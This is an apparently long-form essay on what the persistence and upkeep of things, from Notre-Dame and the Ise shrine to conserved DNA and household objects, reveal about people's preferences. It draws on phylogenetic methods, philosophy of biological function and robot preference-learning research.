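The cathedral had been in poor condition for years before the fire. Rebâtir Notre-Dame de Paris' *Projects seeking support* mentions significant deterioration from ageing materials and centuries of weather. Most of the donors would presumably already have been sorry to lose the building, but they gave on this scale only after watching it burn. Anyone who inferred indifference from the earlier neglect would have been badly wrong. An observer could also overestimate how much people valued the cathedral from the donations, because some of the money was a response to the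 shock. Work planned for 2026 to 2031, including the rose windows and the towers, will cost more than €150 million, of which the organisers still have to raise €130 million.

People at Ise, in central Japan, rebuild the country's most revered Shinto shrine without waiting for damage. They have rebuilt it from scratch every 20 years or so for 1,300 years, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Each rebuilding takes about nine years, and the current one, due to finish in 2033, will cost $390 million. *Ise Jingu (long version)*, a guide from Japan's tourism ministry (MLIT), dates the tradition to 690 and says it covers both main shrines and 14 affiliated ones.

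The form of the main shrines at Ise has persisted, but none of their timber is very old. *Shikinen Sengu, the largest ritual at Ise Jingu, conducted every 20 years*, from the local tourist board Iseshima Kanko, describes this as "changing to remain unchanged". The shrines are better evidence of upkeep than a stone temple of the same age, because the temple might have stood through several centuries of neglect, while the shrines' form can only have lasted because people kept rebuilding them.

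It is harder to say what they wanted to keep. They may care about the design, but also about the ritual, the goddess it honours or the skills carpenters pass on by doing the work. If they care mainly about the ritual, a different design might have served equally well, as long as people had always rebuilt it.

### What spending shows

Spending on upkeep sets a lower limit on what something is worth to the person who pays. Suppose Alice spends $300 a year to keep an old boat afloat, and could let it sink at no cost. If she has thought about it, having the boat must be worth at least $300 a year to her. If the boat were in a dry barn and needed no upkeep, we couldn't infer that minimum from its survival.

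The amount people spend to keep something is only a lower limit on how much they value it. A family photograph in a drawer costs nothing to keep, but its owner might give a month's pay to get it back if it were lost. Spending also depends on what people can afford, so €100 from a pensioner may reflect a stronger wish than €100 million from an oil company.

Compulsion weakens the evidence in a way that we can calculate. If neglect brings a fine, a rational owner pays for upkeep when

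value of the feature + fine > cost of upkeep

so her spending shows only that the value is greater than the cost minus the fine. Suppose the owner of a protected house must either repair the roof for $8,000 or pay a fine of $10,000. If she repairs it, we learn that the roof is worth more than −$2,000 to her. She might be glad to see the house fall down. Disapproval from neighbours works like a fine, except that an observer will find it harder to put a figure on.

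Subsidies have a similar effect. If tax relief covers 60 per cent of a €1,000 gift, the donor gives up only €400. Donors to Notre-Dame could claim tax benefits, so the gifts cost them less than €845 million.

A standing payment, like a pension contribution, can continue out of habit, so it may show little about what the payer wants. Money that someone has to decide to spend each time is better evidence. Ise is a strong case by this standard, because a shrine can't be rebuilt without a deliberate decision. But custom must also put pressure on the people in charge, since few of them would want to be the first to let a 1,300-year tradition lapse.

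High cost also makes random copying a less likely explanation. Copying a neighbour's knot costs nothing, but people are unlikely to keep copying something that costs $390 million each time unless they want it or feel obliged to do it.

### When ten villages are two cases

Societies that have kept the same feature may not be independent evidence that people value it, because they may have inherited it from the same ancestors or borrowed it from one another. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. *Parasites and politics* (Bromham, Hua and colleagues, 2018) recounts Galton's point that customs from a common source are duplicate copies of one original.

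Imagine ten villages that have each had the same steep thatched roof design for 320 years. Suppose that a village whose people didn't care about the design would have a 0.5 per cent chance each year of changing it. If the villages were unrelated, they would have had 3,200 village-years in which to change, and we would expect about 16 changes. The chance of no changes would be about 1 in 9 million, which would be overwhelming evidence that something preserved the design.

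Now suppose that settlers from two old villages founded all ten last year. The ten villages then amount to two independent cases, because for nearly all of the 320 years there were only two villages, and so only about 640 village-years in which the design could have disappeared.

| History of the ten villages | Village-years | Expected changes | Chance of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never related | 3,200 | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
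| Two groups of five, which split 300 years ago | 3,040 | 15.2 | 1 in 4 million |
| Two groups of five, which split 20 years ago | 800 | 4 | 1 in 55 |
| Two groups of five, which split last year | about 640 | 3.2 | 1 in 25 |

Villages with a common ancestry can therefore still provide useful evidence. If they split 300 years ago and have had no contact since, each has had three centuries to drop the roof independently, and together they count for almost as much as ten unrelated villages. Biologists make the same allowance when they add up the branch lengths of a family tree to score evolutionary conservation. Borrowing would weaken the evidence, because a village that gave up the design could copy it back from a neighbour.

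The problem is worse when researchers look for a link between two traits. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) gives the example of 40 species that form two groups of 20 close relatives. The two traits are unrelated within each group, but the groups differ in both. A graph of all 40 species therefore shows two clusters, and a standard test finds a significant relationship because a straight line will always fit two clusters. Felsenstein calculates that the graph contains closer to 3 independent points than 40. Choosing species at random doesn't help, because they still come from the same two groups.

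His solution, called independent contrasts, compares relatives with each other:

1. Take two species that are each other's closest relatives and subtract one from the other, for both traits. These differences arose after the two species split.
2. Divide each difference by the amount of change to expect in the time since the split.
3. Replace the pair with an estimate of their common ancestor.
4. Repeat until only one ancestor is left.

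The large gap between the two groups of 20 then counts as a single comparison, instead of influencing all 40 points. The method assumes that the family tree is right and that traits change in small random steps.

In 1994 Ruth Mace and Mark Pagel proposed similar corrections for human cultures. Mace, in *Introduction to Part II*, describes nine related cultures in which one trait always occurs with another. Both traits may have changed once in an ancestor and passed to its descendants, or both may have changed together four separate times. A count of cultures can't distinguish these histories, but four separate changes are much better evidence of a link. Later methods compare how well two models fit the data, one in which the traits change independently and one in which the state of the first affects how fast the second changes. Using this approach, Clare Holden and Mace found that cultures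 that adopt cattle are more likely to start tracing descent through the father.

Mace warns against assuming that people could not change a trait they inherited. Most mammals have five digits on each limb, but some grazing animals have lost several, which suggests that the other mammals could have lost them too and kept them because they were useful. Similarly, if one village stopped building steep roofs after it moved somewhere dry, that strengthens the evidence that the other villages had a reason to keep theirs.

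Mace also defends borrowing as a source of evidence. A society with no use for a plough has little reason to copy its neighbour's. A distant society that borrows the plough and later goes through the same changes is a valuable extra case. This argument is weaker for customs that spread whether or not they help anybody. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation and writing* (2025) adds that recent borrowing can make a trait look much older than it is, because the method may assign the trait to a distant common ancestor.

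These corrections can remove a lot of apparent evidence. In *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*, Verkerk, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) tested 191 proposed universals of grammar, such as the rule that languages with the verb at the end tend to put "in" or "on" after the noun. Simple tests supported 174 of them, but only 89 were still supported when the researchers allowed for common descent and geographical closeness. Of those, 60 also passed a test of whether the features had evolved together. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* repeated 12 published comparisons of countries, and half of the results disappeared.

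Even independent cases may share a cause other than preference. Bromham and colleagues mention that countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes, probably because wealthier countries do more of both. If unrelated villages in snowy places all keep steep roofs, the villagers may care only about staying dry, not about the shape of the roof. To find out, one would have to change something and see what they do.

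### Removing something to see what people do

When a bomb or fire destroys something, it creates an accidental experiment in whether people will restore it. Somebody could run a deliberate one by taking down a garden fence and seeing whether the owner puts it back. This would be better evidence that the owner values the fence than its survival is, just as deleting a conserved DNA sequence from a mouse shows more about whether the sequence matters than aligning it with the same sequence in other species. But restoration need not involve a preference, since skin heals and an automatic sprinkler will turn a brown lawn green again.

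*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had changed.

Their main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares of icy floor and can go left or right. One time in four, it slips and ends up on the side opposite the one it chose. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it goes right, and 0.30 if it goes left. If the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that wants cheese will learn to go left. It should also go left if the cheese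 stays on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. A mouse that only had a habit of turning right would keep turning right in both cases.

The same test can distinguish care from habit in a person. Alice walks around the vase in her hallway every day. If somebody moves the vase to the other side and she changes her path to avoid it, she is probably protecting the vase. If she keeps to her old path and bumps into the vase, her path was a habit and the vase had survived by luck. To test the cleaner who dusts a vase she detests, one could leave the vase where it is and stop paying her to dust it. If she then stops dusting, she was doing it for the money.

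People can adapt only to changes they know about. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change the mouse can learn about over many trials from one the experimenters make after its behaviour is fixed. If they move the cheese once without warning, the mouse will still go right, but that does not mean it has stopped wanting cheese. Similarly, if Alice doesn't replace a missing vase, she may not have noticed it is gone.

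The definition also deals with the sprinkler. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater somebody has altered to cool the room. The thermostat will not adapt, so by itself it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as one. Likewise, if a sprinkler keeps a lawn green, we should look for the preference in whoever installed it.

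An experimenter also has to wait long enough. Hiroshima's centre took five years to recover and the typical bombed city about 15, so an observer who left after a year might have concluded that nobody wanted either. People may also fail to restore something they valued because they can't afford to, because they expect somebody else to do it, or because a replacement would not be the same. A widow might not replace her husband's broken watch even if she valued it more than anything else in the house.

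The most serious objection is that the test can destroy the thing whose value it is meant to measure. Nobody could justify burning a cathedral to find out whether people would rebuild it, and breaking Alice's vase to see whether she minds would harm her if she does. Mace notes that experiments on human groups are limited anyway, and that many customs belong to a whole society, which leaves little variation among individuals to study. Kenton and colleagues suggest their method mainly for settings where experiments are easy to run, such as software simulations. In a home, a robot could make only small changes that are easy to undo, such as moving a vase along a shelf to see whether anyone moves it back.

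It is usually easier to ask people. Kenton and colleagues point out that one can tell people in ordinary language that their actions would have different effects, without changing those effects. A robot could ask Alice what she would do if the vase broke. If her answers are right 95 per cent of the time whether or not she cares, a "yes, I'd mind" multiplies the odds that she cares by 19, much more than five years of survival did in the hallway with a 2 per cent monthly risk. But answers take no effort to give, and people may claim to value things that they would give up nothing to keep.

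Asking also works only for things somebody thinks to ask about. A robot could use survival to choose its questions, and ask about the old vase in the busy hallway before the one in the locked cabinet.

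## Two meanings of function, and which one persistence supports

When a stretch of DNA has hardly changed in 80 million years, biologists usually say it has a function. They may mean that it does something, or that what it does explains why it is still there. The second claim is stronger, and long survival is much more directly relevant to it.

### The heart's pumping and its sound

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Doctors find the sound useful, but nearly everyone would say that the heart's function is to pump. Philosophers have disagreed for about 50 years over why the pumping counts as the heart's function and the sound does not.

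Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Hearts exist because they pump blood, not because they make noise. *Functions* (Godfrey-Smith, 1993) describes much of the later debate as a refinement of Wright's idea, including work by writers who resist that description.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, among others, explained the "because" through history. Animals whose hearts pumped better left more descendants, and today's animals inherited those hearts. Having a louder heart gave no such advantage. Pumping, rather than making noise, is therefore the heart's selected-effect function, meaning the effect for which selection favoured the trait.

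Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, argued that biologists use functions to explain how a whole system does what it does. On his definition, a part's function is something it can do that helps explain a capacity of the system. Pumping is a function of the heart, for example, because it helps explain how the circulatory system can carry food and oxygen around the body. Philosophers now call this a causal-role function, and it does not depend on the heart's history.

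The heart's sound is harder for Cummins to exclude, because the circulatory system can also produce a throbbing noise at various speeds, and the heartbeat explains how. Cummins replies that there is little point in talking of functions here, since the noise of the whole is much like the noises of its parts. Such talk is useful when simple parts combine in a complicated way to do something quite different from what each does alone. He accepts that this is a matter of degree, and that the sound could have a function in explaining something psychological. Whether it has one therefore depends on which capacity an investigator wants to explain.

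### What each account explains better

The selected-effect account handles malfunction better than Cummins's account does. A heart that can no longer pump still has the function of pumping, because its history has not changed. On Cummins's definition, a part must be able to perform its function, so the failed heart has lost that function. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, considers it important that a device can have a function it is unable to perform. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, adds that physiologists need a notion of normal function to explain how bodies work, and that they do not use the one Cummins originally defined.

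The causal-role account works better when nobody knows the history. William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart drives blood around the body, more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of natural selection. Cummins imagines pigeons that no longer benefit from flying. An anatomist would still say that their wings enable them to fly, and explain their skeleton in terms of flight.

New traits are another difficulty for the selected-effect account. Keeling, Garza and colleagues (2019), in *The meanings of 'function' in biology*, consider a new protein that happens to benefit the organism that has it. The protein has no selected-effect function yet, however useful it is, because past selection doesn't explain its presence.

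Cummins also objected that what hearts do cannot explain why animals have them. An animal has a heart because it inherited a genetic plan for one. Mutations alter such plans regardless of what would be useful, and selection can remove bad plans but cannot rewrite them. His example is the contractile vacuole, a tiny chamber that pumps excess water out of single-celled organisms in fresh water. Some of their relatives in the sea also have one, although they tend to lose water instead. Cummins thinks the vacuole is almost certainly present for the same reason in both.

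This is incomplete as an account of how complex organs arise, because when selection makes a slightly better heart common, it increases the number of animals in which the next improvement can appear. But even if Cummins were right about how organs arise, eliminating bad plans is enough to explain why a good one is still around. Sterner and colleagues offer their account of conserved functions partly as an answer to Cummins. Their account does not require a trait to be an adaptation.

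Pluralists hold that biology needs both meanings. A surgeon wants to know what the heart is doing in this patient, and an evolutionary biologist wants to know why vertebrates have hearts at all. Neither answer can replace the other, which is the best argument for pluralism. In *We simply cannot go on being so vague about ‘function’*, Doolittle (2018) allows that there may be no right or wrong choice of meaning, and that biologists could do without the word. But he thinks it is clearly wrong to use findings about what something does to refute a claim about why it is there.

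Biologists seldom say which meaning they intend. Keeling and her three co-authors each read the same 20 abstracts about newly formed genes, which used "function" or a related word 42 times. Each reader sorted every use into one or more of five meanings, and all four chose the same single meaning in only five cases. After discussion, they agreed on a single meaning for 26. The sample is small and comes from one field, but these readers knew the field and were looking for ambiguity, so ordinary readers probably do no better.

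### Is 80 per cent of the genome functional?

The ENCODE project announced in 2012 that 80.4 per cent of the human genome was functional. It counted a stretch of DNA as functional if, for example, cells copied it into RNA, proteins attached to it or it carried certain chemical marks. *Science* ran a headline about a "eulogy for junk DNA". Junk DNA is DNA that contributes nothing to an organism's survival or reproduction.

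In 2013, Dan Graur and colleagues accused the ENCODE project of a logical error. Cells transcribe working genes, but it doesn't follow that everything they transcribe is a working gene. Graur, Zheng and Azevedo (2015), in *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function*, use the example of a car that hits a pedestrian. By ENCODE's reasoning, the bonnet's function would be to harm the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's function would be to dent the bonnet.

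The comparison is fair to ENCODE's definition but not to Cummins's, which requires a part to help explain some interesting capacity of a system. Doolittle, Brunet and colleagues (2014), in *Distinguishing between “Function” and “Effect” in Genome Biology*, call anything that falls short of this a "mere effect", such as a DNA sequence that a laboratory enzyme happens to cut. They would keep the word "function" for selected effects and call everything else an effect, an activity or a role.

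Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, set out three questions to ask about any stretch of DNA:

1. Does it have a detectable effect on the organism, even a purely biochemical one?
2. Does that effect now help the organism to survive and reproduce?
3. Does past selection for that help explain why the DNA is there, or why it has the sequence it has?

They say ENCODE addressed only the first meaning. The repeated DNA letters that cause Huntington's disease would count as functional in that sense, since they have an effect, but nobody thinks that people have these repeats because the disease is good for them.

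In *Is junk DNA bunk?*, Doolittle (2013) imagined applying ENCODE's methods to much larger genomes. The African lungfish has 132 billion letters of DNA (The New York Times, 2015), more than 40 times as many as a human. Suppose researchers using these methods found the same amount of functional DNA in the lungfish as in humans, about 2.5 billion letters. The other 98 per cent of the lungfish genome would then look like junk, and it would be odd if the human genome had so little junk.

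Suppose instead that they found 80 per cent of the lungfish genome, or more than 100 billion letters, to be functional. Then either the lungfish is vastly more complicated than a human, it needs far more DNA to do similar jobs, or the methods count much DNA that makes no difference to the fish. Doolittle and Brunet expect that cells would transcribe a similar share of the lungfish genome, and they doubt that the fish needs it all. They also mention the pufferfish, which has about as many protein-coding genes as a human but an eighth of the DNA.

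The thought experiment doesn't show how much human DNA is junk, and it doesn't rule out that some DNA matters only as bulk. Cells with more DNA tend to be larger, so selection might favour a certain quantity of DNA without favouring any particular sequence. Doolittle and Brunet compare such DNA to ballast. A conservation score would not detect this role, just as tracking one particular brick would not reveal that a household always keeps *some* brick by the door to prop it open.

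Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defend a high estimate of how much of the genome is functional. They argue that extra sets of chromosomes account for some of the giant genomes, and that sequences that control genes can change more freely than genes can. They also call the evidence from conservation circular, because it assumes that old mobile DNA has no function and then uses that DNA as the baseline. This worry is reasonable, because selection on that DNA would distort the estimated neutral rate, as selection on synonymous sites can.

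But the error would have to be enormous for the 80.4 per cent figure to be right. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* puts most estimates of the share under purifying selection between 3 and 15 per cent. Even a 2007 estimate that Mattick co-authored, which allowed generously for functional DNA that conservation misses, came to only 20 per cent. Doolittle and Brunet also quote Ponting's finding, which does not depend on the same baseline, that insertions and deletions in mobile DNA are distributed almost exactly as they would be if they occurred at random. This suggests that most mobile DNA is free to change.

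Some members of ENCODE accepted the distinction between the two meanings. Kellis, Wold and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to Brunet and Doolittle*, say that the catalogue contains both selected-effect and causal-role elements, and that researchers have linked variation in both kinds to human traits and disease. That link is a good reason to have the catalogue. Selection acts only weakly against an illness that begins at 70, so a doctor looking for its causes should not search only conserved DNA. *Genetic effects of sequence-conserved enhancer-like elements on human complex traits* describes conservation and biochemical activity as complementary guides to the DNA that affects complex traits.

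It does not follow that most of the genome affects health, and the reply doesn't show that most of it has been selected for anything. The project has since worded its claims more carefully. *Perspectives on ENCODE* (2020) describes nearly a million "candidate" elements in human DNA that "may serve functional roles" in controlling genes. The dispute continues, and *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) still treats junk as the null hypothesis, so anyone who claims a sequence is functional has to show it.

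### A protein that became necessary by accident

Selection can preserve something it did not build. Linquist and colleagues therefore divide selected-effect functions into two kinds. An origin function explains how selection built up a trait, as when animals with slightly better hearts left more descendants over many generations. A trait has a maintenance function if it remains because organisms that lose it do worse.

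Their example of a maintenance function without an origin function comes from the mould *Neurospora crassa*. Some of its genes contain an intron, which the cell must cut out of the RNA copy before the copy will work.

1. In some strains, the intron's RNA folds into a shape that lets it cut itself out without help.
2. In other strains, an unrelated protein happened to stick to the RNA and hold it in shape. At first the RNA did not need this support.
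3. With the protein in place, mutations that weakened the fold did no harm, and some of them spread by drift.
4. The weakened RNA now needs the protein, so purifying selection acts against losing it.

This process is called constructive neutral evolution. It is hard to reverse because several mutations may have weakened the fold. If three mutations are each enough to stop the RNA from folding unaided, all three would have to reverse before the mould could manage without the protein again.

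The mould's ancestors removed introns without help. The mould had come to need the protein to do this, but was no better at it than they had been. A researcher who deleted the protein would find that the intron no longer came out, and might wrongly suppose that the protein had evolved to remove it. Conservation wouldn't reveal the mistake because, as Linquist and colleagues point out, it is evidence that selection removed harmful changes, but not of how the trait first came about.

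Some of them have suggested that the machinery that removes introns in animals and plants gained much of its complexity this way. It uses scores of proteins, although the process probably began with RNA that cut itself out. No one yet knows how many traits have each kind of function, and Linquist and colleagues call this arguably biology's deepest unsolved question.

Philosophers and biologists have not always known how to classify such cases. Doolittle and Brunet gave them a separate category in 2017, because selection explains why the traits persist but did not favour their first appearance. The term "maintenance function", which Doolittle helped propose three years later, makes them easier to classify.

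Doolittle and Brunet also describe a pair of genes that could mislead anyone who tests function by removing things. One gene makes a toxin and the other makes its antidote. Deleting only the antidote gene harms the organism, so that gene looks essential, but deleting both does no harm. A bucket under a leaking roof is similar. Taking it away ruins the floor, and a family would replace it at once, even though they would rather have a sound roof and no bucket.

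### DNA that persists by copying itself

Transposable elements are pieces of mobile DNA. They and their remains make up about half of human DNA. An element that copies itself more often becomes more common, even if it does nothing for the organism or slightly harms it. Doolittle and Brunet say these elements have functions "for themselves, not for us".

Some copies have since become useful to their hosts, for example as switches for genes, but the elements' own copying already explains why genomes contain so much mobile DNA. According to Doolittle and Brunet, many authors have suggested that genomes contain so much of it because it might prove useful one day. Selection cannot favour DNA now for a benefit that its owner's distant descendants may receive.

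Mobile DNA shows the risk of inferring function from abundance. It is very common, and some of it is very old, but less than 2 per cent shows signs of constraint in the figures that Doolittle and Brunet quote.

A chain letter spreads in much the same way. It promises good luck to people who copy it and misfortune to those who don't, so it may circulate for decades among people who would all prefer that it stopped. The number of copies is good evidence that the letter gets people to copy it, but hardly any evidence that they like it.

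### Lasting longer without leaving copies

Vases don't have offspring, so the usual selected-effect account doesn't apply to them. Some philosophers have extended it to things that merely outlast others. Justin Garson's main example is the developing brain, which makes more connections between nerve cells than it keeps. These connections compete to survive. In Garson's view, whatever a surviving connection did to outlast the others can be its function, even though it never reproduced.

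Frédéric Bouchard has argued that fitness should depend on persistence. A grove of aspens can live for thousands of years as one plant that spreads from its roots, and an ecosystem may last without reproducing. Doolittle has applied a similar idea to branches of the tree of life, some of which survive while others go extinct. He and Brunet mention that species with a lot of mobile DNA might last longer or split into new species more often, because a copy of that DNA occasionally turns into something useful. If so, the group of species would benefit, rather than any individual animal.

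Critics object that this makes functions too easy to acquire. Hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones, but few people would say the function of a pebble's hardness is to keep it whole. Garson answers that the competitors must belong to a population whose members affect one another's chances of surviving, as the connections in a brain do. That excludes most rocks, but it may not exclude pebbles that grind against each other in the surf, because a hard pebble there wears away its neighbours.

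Survival without reproduction is also limited in what it can produce. When organisms reproduce, a useful change spreads to many descendants, any of which can acquire another. Something that only lasts has to acquire every improvement itself. Doolittle replies that the longer it lasts, the more time it has to do so, but this is a much slower way to produce anything complicated.

The extended account is unhelpful for vases. If thick vases outlast thin ones in a careless household, thickness explains which vases are left. One could say that the function of the thick glass is to resist breaking, but that would tell us nothing about what the household values, because nobody there paid attention to any of the vases.

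### A sundial, a charm and a pillar

Beth Preston, a philosopher of material culture, applies both meanings of function to artefacts. An artefact has a proper function if people keep making things of its kind because earlier ones did something well. It has a system function if it is useful in its current setting. A spoon's proper function is to carry food to the mouth, and it acquires a system function when someone uses it to open a tin of paint.

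Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas give people's intentions a larger role. In their theory, an artefact has a function as part of a use plan, a series of actions for achieving some goal with it. The designers chose the artefact for something they believed it could do, and passed the plan on to users. They must have some justification for that belief.

The two accounts give different answers about a charm against the evil eye. No charm has ever protected anyone from the evil eye, so that can't be why people went on making them for centuries. They made them because they *believed* the charms worked. Cummins had noticed this difference when discussing biology. A designer puts a part in a machine because they believe it will do something, whether or not it does, while natural selection responds only to what a trait really does. A charm's long history may therefore be good evidence that people wanted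 protection, but it doesn't show that the charm protected them.

Cummins also describes a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic and lodged there. Local people have used it as a sundial for centuries. He accepts that telling the time is its function, since regular use can give a thing a function, but denies that this explains why the stone is there, because nobody put it there. He is right about how the stone arrived, but if they have propped it up after storms and stopped a farmer from carting it away, its use as a sundial explains why it is *still* there. It would then have a maintenance function without an origin function, like the protein in the mould.

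Suppose a couple buy a house with a pillar in the middle of the kitchen. It supports nothing, and they would never have chosen it, but removing it would cost too much. After a few years they rest some shelves on it. The pillar now has a causal role, because the shelves would fall without it. That role does not yet explain why the pillar is still there, since the cost of removing it would have been enough to keep it there without the shelves.

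Then a builder working on the house offers to take the pillar out for free, and the couple refuse because of the shelves. From that day the pillar has a maintenance function. The couple keep it for what it does, although neither they nor anyone before them wanted a pillar there. They might still prefer a kitchen with no pillar and shelves on the wall.

| | In an organism | In a house |
|---|---|---|
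| Selected or made for an effect, and kept for it | a heart, for pumping | a kettle, for boiling water |
| Kept for an effect, but not selected or made for it | the protein that holds the mould's RNA in shape | the pillar that holds up the shelves |
| Selected or made for an effect, but no longer kept for it | a relic; Linquist and colleagues give the appendix as an example | a fireplace that nobody has lit for 50 years |
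| Neither | RNA that a cell makes by accident | dust |

All eight may be equally old. The relic and the fireplace are still there because nothing has removed them yet, so their age is at most evidence that they once had a use.

### What a survival test can support

Something can have a causal role without any history of survival. The shelves depended on the pillar from the first afternoon, and an observer could have found that out by leaning on the pillar. Survival also doesn't show that something has a causal role anyone would care about, since dust can stay on a vase for a long time and have little effect.

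Origin functions need different evidence, because the fact that something later stayed the same cannot show what it was originally for. An architect's drawing might show what the pillar was meant to hold up, and comparisons between species can sometimes show that selection favoured a series of changes.

A survival test is best suited to maintenance functions. If a feature would probably have disappeared without selection or upkeep, and it has not, then something about it was probably worth keeping. This conclusion is only as reliable as the null model behind it, and it doesn't identify what was worth keeping. The heart's thump is as old as its pumping, and every species that kept one kept the other, so we can't tell which of them selection preserved by comparing how long they have lasted.

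To find out, we have to separate the two effects. Cummins mentions that surgeons have used artificial pumps to keep blood flowing. If a patient does well with a silent pump, and would die with a device that thumped without pumping, the heart's sound was a by-product. Doolittle gives a genetic example. A stretch of DNA may matter because it holds other sequences the right distance apart, and cells may also happen to copy it into RNA. If selection preserves the DNA sequence, the RNA will look just as conserved, even if it does nothing.

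An old vase on a hall table may hold flowers, hide a crack in the plaster and remind its owner of her aunt. Its survival in a busy hallway suggests that somebody took care of it, but doesn't show which of these was the reason. If she has the wall replastered and gives the vase away the same week, she probably kept it to hide the crack.

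## From upkeep to preference: whose, and for what purpose

Even when upkeep is certain, the last step of the argument, from upkeep to preference, can go wrong. The upkeep may be a means to something else, as when somebody looks after a vase but only wants something hidden behind it. It may serve one person at another's expense, or the arrangement may have produced the preference, rather than the reverse. People also want some things that leave no upkeep to observe.

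### Boxes the day before a move

Suppose a robot arrives at Alice's flat the day before she moves out and finds 30 full boxes, taped, labelled and stacked. Packing them must have taken hours, so the robot concludes that Alice wants a living room full of boxes.

Shah, who raised this example, traces the error to an assumption in RLSP, the algorithm that infers preferences from a single observed state. The algorithm treats Alice's plans as ending when the robot arrives, so it can explain the packing only by inferring that she wants packed boxes for their own sake. A model that allowed for Alice being partway through a plan could also attribute the packing to a wish to move house, which is much more likely.

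The mistake is harmless for one evening, because the robot should leave the boxes alone either way. It matters a week later, when a robot that has inferred Alice likes full boxes might try to stop her from unpacking them.

Time helps a little to separate means from ends. Most means disappear once they have served their purpose, so boxes that are still there after ten years are probably not being stored just until a van collects them. But some purposes are ongoing, and a patient may take the same pill every morning for 40 years without liking pills. To tell whether something is only a means, one would have to achieve its end another way and see whether the person still kept it up. The patient, for example, would stop taking the pills if a doctor cured the illness.

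### Whose preference

RLSP also assumes that only one person has acted in the room. Suppose five people share a house, and the one who pays the heating bill keeps the thermostat locked at 16 degrees. That person has deliberately kept the temperature the same for years, but it shows only what they want. A robot that kept the house at 16 degrees out of respect for "the household" would be favoring that person over the other four.

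Upkeep can even be evidence that other people want the opposite. The East German government maintained the Berlin Wall for 28 years at great expense, which is good evidence that it wanted the wall. But it needed guards because so many citizens wanted to leave. About three million had left before the wall went up, and when the guards stopped turning people back in November 1989, crowds crossed on the first night. An observer who looked only at how long the wall stood and how much it cost would have learned what the government wanted, but not what other people wanted.

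Guards don't always mean this. A museum has them because a few people would steal the paintings, but most visitors are glad the paintings are there. What guards mean depends on who is resisting the arrangement and how many of them there are.

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill made a similar argument about the laws and customs that put women under the authority of men. He argued that nobody would need to ban women from an occupation if they were naturally unfit for it, so a ban makes sense only if some women would otherwise enter. He also pointed out that women had been protesting in print and petitioning Parliament for the vote, and that nobody could know how many more shared those wishes but had learned to keep quiet.

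People can keep an institution going even if nearly all of them would vote to end it, just as typists can keep an awkward keyboard in use. One objection is that rulers are few, so an institution that most people hated could not last. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that all government rests on opinion because the rulers are so outnumbered. But the opinion it needs may be only a belief about what other people will do. Each person might be better off if everyone refused to obey, but someone who refuses alone goes to prison.

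### A breathable atmosphere and a messy room

Human lungs evolved to suit the atmosphere, so no one had to alter it to make it breathable. A method that infers preferences from upkeep will therefore miss people's wish for breathable air.

RLSP might also reach a worse conclusion, that people like carbon dioxide, because they have raised the amount in the air by about half since the eighteenth century. People wanted heat, transport and steel, and the gas was a by-product.

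A lack of upkeep is weak evidence that people do not care about a feature if nothing has threatened it. In 1970, for example, an observer would have found no sign that anybody cared about the ozone layer. Scientists then found that certain industrial gases were destroying it, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase those gases out. People already had good reason to want the ozone layer's protection from ultraviolet light, but they had not previously needed to act to keep it.

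People also leave a wish unmet when fulfilling it would mean giving up something they value more. Bob is busy, and his room is messy. Say a tidy room is worth 10 points a week to him, tidying takes two hours, and he values each free hour at 8 points. He would give up 16 points to gain 10, so he leaves the mess. An observer who knew he would be giving up 16 points could infer only that tidiness is worth less than that to him. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the general point that people who fail to reach an achievable goal did not necessarily want to fail.

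How strongly Bob's messy room suggests that he doesn't care about tidiness depends on how busy he is. Suppose people who don't care have messy rooms 95 per cent of the time, however busy they are, while people who like tidiness have messy rooms 80 per cent of the time when they are busy and 10 per cent of the time when their evenings are free. The mess then raises the odds that Bob doesn't care by a factor of about 1.2 if he is busy and 9.5 if his evenings are free.

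This case is a problem for robots that learn people's preferences from the state of their rooms. The state of Bob's room reflects the time and effort that tidying takes him. A robot could tidy while he is at work, with almost no effort on his part, so he would want the room kept differently if he had one. If the robot left everything as it was, it would preserve a compromise that Bob no longer has to make.

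### Learning to like what one has

In Aesop's fable, a fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to introduce adaptive preferences, which people form when they unknowingly adjust their wants to what they can get. He distinguished this adjustment from deliberately training oneself to be content, and from learning by experience that the grapes really are sour.

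When a preference is adaptive, it is correct to infer from a thing's persistence that someone prefers it now, but wrong to infer that it persisted because they preferred it. Alice may have lived with her landlord's brown curtains for so long that she would now be sorry to lose them. She does prefer them, and a robot should leave them alone. But the fact that they have hung there for 20 years is no evidence that they suited her better than others would have, because she came to prefer them by living with them and might have become just as fond of blue ones.

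Mill thought that men held power over women partly by shaping what women wanted. Men, he wrote, wanted in the woman closest to them "not a forced slave but a willing one", and had used the whole of education to that end. If he was right, a survey in 1869 that found wives contented would have been weak evidence for the marriage laws, because those laws and the upbringing that went with them had helped produce the contentment.

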